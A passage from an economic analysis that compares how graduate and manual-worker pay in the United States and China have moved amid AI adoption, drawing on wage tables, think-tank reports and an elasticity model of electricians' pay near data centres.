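| None | −5% |

Real pay at the 10th percentile rose by about 65 cents an hour, or roughly 5 percent, between early 2022 and late 2023, according to the Cleveland Fed's figures. Most people without degrees earn more than the 10th percentile wage and probably gained less. Garcia and Glasner report that real wage growth turned negative in the past year although unemployment stayed low. The United States is therefore probably between the middle two rows, with graduates' average real pay flat or slightly down.

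Real pay at the 80th and 90th percentiles, where graduates are common, still rose a little in 2025, which looks more like stagnation than a fall. Percentiles mix people with and without degrees, so they are only a rough guide to graduate pay. Slow growth fits the account in FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026), in which AI takes over entry-level graduate tasks and raises productivity, but wages don't keep up.

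Some evidence suggests the gap has started to widen again. The Center for American Progress's *Working-Class People Struggle To Find Opportunities in Trump’s Economy* (2026) reports that graduates' pay is growing faster than other workers', by a margin not seen since the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. The graduate premium could still be lower than in 2022 if most of its fall came early. But an early fall is hard to reconcile with the "sustained contraction" that Azar and colleagues describe, unless the two analyses define their groups differently.

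### The Burning Glass analysis and its critics

In September 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market think tank, published an analysis that many people took as proof of a blue-collar boom. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, found that unemployment among people aged 22 to 34 without a college degree had rarely been lower in two decades. Unemployment among graduates of the same age had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the recession of 2007 to 2009. The Wall Street Journal reported on the analysis, and To Vima carried its report.

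Levanon compared each group's unemployment rate with its own range since 2003. Suppose the rate for roofers is usually 8 percent and is now 5 percent, while the rate for accountants has risen from 2 to 3 percent. By this method, the job market is good for roofers and bad for accountants, although roofers are still more likely to be unemployed.

In the year to July 2026, unemployment among people aged 25 to 54 averaged 2.7 percent for graduates, 3.6 percent for those with some college education and 4.7 percent for those with only a high-school diploma. These rates leave out people who aren't looking for work. Among younger people, roughly 14 percent of graduates are outside the labour force, compared with almost 25 percent of those who stopped at high school.

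One result in the analysis does fit the economic models. The more physical and in-person an occupation is, the lower its unemployment tends to be by its own historical standards. Nurses, security guards and construction workers are doing well on this measure. But Levanon didn't measure pay, and he gives several explanations for the pattern: older tradespeople are retiring, immigration has dropped, more Americans have degrees, and AI is taking over entry-level office work.

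Dustin Guastella, a Teamsters union official, argues in UnHerd (2026) that lower pay for knowledge workers hasn't raised pay for most manual workers, and that many of the new jobs are badly paid. Restaurants and bars accounted for 59,000 of the 162,000 jobs the economy added in August. Guastella expects the college premium to keep shrinking without any matching gain for manual workers, as graduates compete for the same middling jobs.

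Pay data from mid-2026 support part of his argument. According to the Hiring Lab, wages in accommodation and food services were growing by 2.6 percent a year, the slowest rate of any industry. Wage growth there and in transport and warehousing had slowed by more than a percentage point in a year. EPI is also sceptical about the other half of the story. Its *Class of 2026* reports that young graduates' position has weakened, but that they are mostly doing no worse than young people without degrees.

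### Pay in the trades and nursing

Guastella makes an exception for skilled trades such as electricians, solar installers and heating and cooling technicians, whose pay he says has risen by 30 percent in four years, or almost 7 percent a year. Official medians show much slower growth in the best-known trades. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates and a rise in consumer prices of about 10 percent over the three years they cover.

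| | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | $46,310 | $50,980 | +10% | None |
| Electricians | $60,240 | $63,190 | +5% | −5% |
| Plumbers | $60,090 | $63,800 | +6% | −3% |
| Registered nurses | $81,220 | $97,550 | +20% | +9% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $30,180 | $35,800 | +19% | +8% |

By these figures, nurses and aides gained on other workers while electricians and plumbers fell behind. This fits poorly with the popular claim, which usually uses electricians as its example.

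The official medians may understate the trades' gains, because the survey's three-year averaging hides part of any recent jump and an influx of apprentices would pull the median down. The 30 percent figure also covers a wider group, including robotics technicians and wind turbine mechanics. But the Employment Cost Index, which avoids most of the distortion from changes in the mix of workers, rose only 4.0 percent for construction, extraction and farm workers in the year to June 2026. That was faster than for office staff, but well below 7 percent.

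### Data centres, retirements and immigration

Where manual pay has risen, cheap knowledge work is only one of several possible reasons. The explanations predict different things.

| Cause | Who gains most | Manual jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | Electricians and cooling technicians, especially near the sites | Rise |
| Retirements | Workers in trades with an older workforce | Fall until new people qualify |
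| Limits on immigration | Workers in construction and other industries that hire many immigrants | Fall |
| Cheaper knowledge work | In-person workers in general | Rise if office workers can switch |

Data centres raise pay through ordinary demand for construction. Suppose they need an extra 75,700 electricians, a tenth of the American workforce in that trade. For a small change:

percentage rise in pay ≈ percentage rise in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

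The supply elasticity is the percentage increase in the number of electricians when their pay rises by 1 percent. If the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is only 0.5, because training takes four years, pay rises by about 7 percent. Once more people have qualified and the supply elasticity has risen to 2, the gain shrinks to about 3 percent. If construction then stops, the new electricians will still be in the trade, and pay could fall below its starting level.

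This gain has little to do with complementarity. Electricians would gain just as much if the companies were building car factories, and their gain doesn't depend on AI making office workers redundant. Guastella expects it to fade, along with the effect of Joe Biden's public investment in infrastructure. He also expects the wave of retirements to end, but Levanon thinks the decline in the number of workers without degrees will last.

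Higher demand for manual work should raise both pay and the number of jobs, while a shortage of workers raises pay but reduces jobs, so employment figures help to tell the two apart. According to the Center for American Progress, manufacturing, construction, transport and warehousing, utilities and mining together lost 166,000 jobs between February 2025 and January 2026. The Center blames tariff uncertainty and severe restrictions on immigration. If blue-collar jobs were disappearing while unemployment among manual workers was unusually low, part of the reason must be that fewer people were available to do them.

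The official pay figures don't support complementarity either. Cheaper design, scheduling and paperwork should help plumbing firms at least as much as home-care agencies, yet plumbers' median pay fell behind. Staff shortages after the pandemic are a simpler explanation for the raises in hospitals and care homes. None of this refutes the models, which describe an economy where AI does far more office work than it did in 2025.

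### China's blue-collar wages

China seems to offer a clearer example. *China’s Blue-Collar Wage Growth Beats White-Collar Pay for Sixth Year* (Guo, 2026), an article for the news service Yicai, reports that blue-collar pay in China has grown faster than white-collar pay for six years in a row. The claim comes from a think tank, linked to a Beijing university, that surveyed 28,450 blue-collar workers. *中国：消費低迷の深層・非正規雇用の急増* (齋藤, 2026), a report for the Japanese research firm Daiwa, reproduces the survey's figures for average monthly income.

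| Year | White-collar, yuan | Blue-collar, yuan | Ratio | Gap, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6,212 | 2,868 | 2.17 | 3,344 |
| 2019 | 7,362 | 5,667 | 1.30 | 1,695 |
| 2023 | 8,388 | 6,043 | 1.39 | 2,345 |
| 2025 | 8,480 | 6,230 | 1.36 | 2,250 |

The headline does not match these numbers. Between 2019 and 2025, white-collar income rose by 15 percent and blue-collar income by 10 percent. The gap narrowed slightly between 2023 and 2025 but was still wider than in 2019. Most of the catching up happened several years before ChatGPT. 齋藤 attributes that earlier catching up to demand for couriers and building workers at a time when universities were producing more graduates than there were good jobs for.

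Official statistics show the same pattern for 2025. In the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*, pay at larger companies rose by 5.0 percent for professional and technical staff, 2.9 percent for service workers, 2.8 percent for production workers and 1.9 percent for office staff. Office staff pay therefore fell relative to manual workers' pay, while professionals increased their lead over both. The "office staff" category includes security guards and firefighters, and the survey leaves out the self-employed and freelancers.

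Much of the fast growth in blue-collar income in China comes from gig work. Capelouto (2026), in *Chinese blue-collar wage growth outpaces white-collar jobs*, reads the trend as a sign of the gig economy's strength. Food delivery riders earned 8,325 yuan a month in 2025, after three years of income growth above 10 percent a year. But they made only 37.30 yuan an hour, so a typical rider must have worked about 51 hours a week. 齋藤 notes that delivery platforms pay riders bonuses for completing more orders. Maternity carers earned the most, at 10,128 yuan a month, which 齋藤 links to an ageing population and more dual-income couples.

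Monthly income also makes gig work look better paid than it is. For a regular employee's pension, the employer contributes 16 percent of a reference wage and the worker 8 percent, while flexible workers generally pay the whole contribution themselves, at 20 percent. 齋藤 doubts that flexible workers' gains will last, partly because self-driving vehicles could replace couriers.

China provides evidence of crowding in gig work. AsiaOne's *China's booming gig economy masks job market pain, strains welfare system* (2026) reports that tens of millions of people are moving from formal jobs into gig work. One is a software tester who lost his job and now drives for a ride-hailing app. He said he had little hope of returning to the technology sector. Jennings (2026), in *Why more Chinese university graduates turn to flexible work, skip higher degrees*, describes graduates also moving into gig work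 as their pay growth trails the national average. In some fields, they are competing for fewer jobs. Caixin's *China’s Gig Economy Boom Cools, Widening a Blue-Collar Divide* (2026) reports falling employment in ride-hailing, trucking and livestreaming, while workers with better skills and customer ratings pull ahead.

Crowding may be affecting office pay as well. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that exposure to generative AI goes with higher pay for less educated workers, but that this advantage shrinks as education rises. Exposure goes with lower pay where competition for jobs is fiercest. The study attributes this pattern to AI helping less skilled people do work that used to require more education, which puts them in competition with the graduates already doing it.
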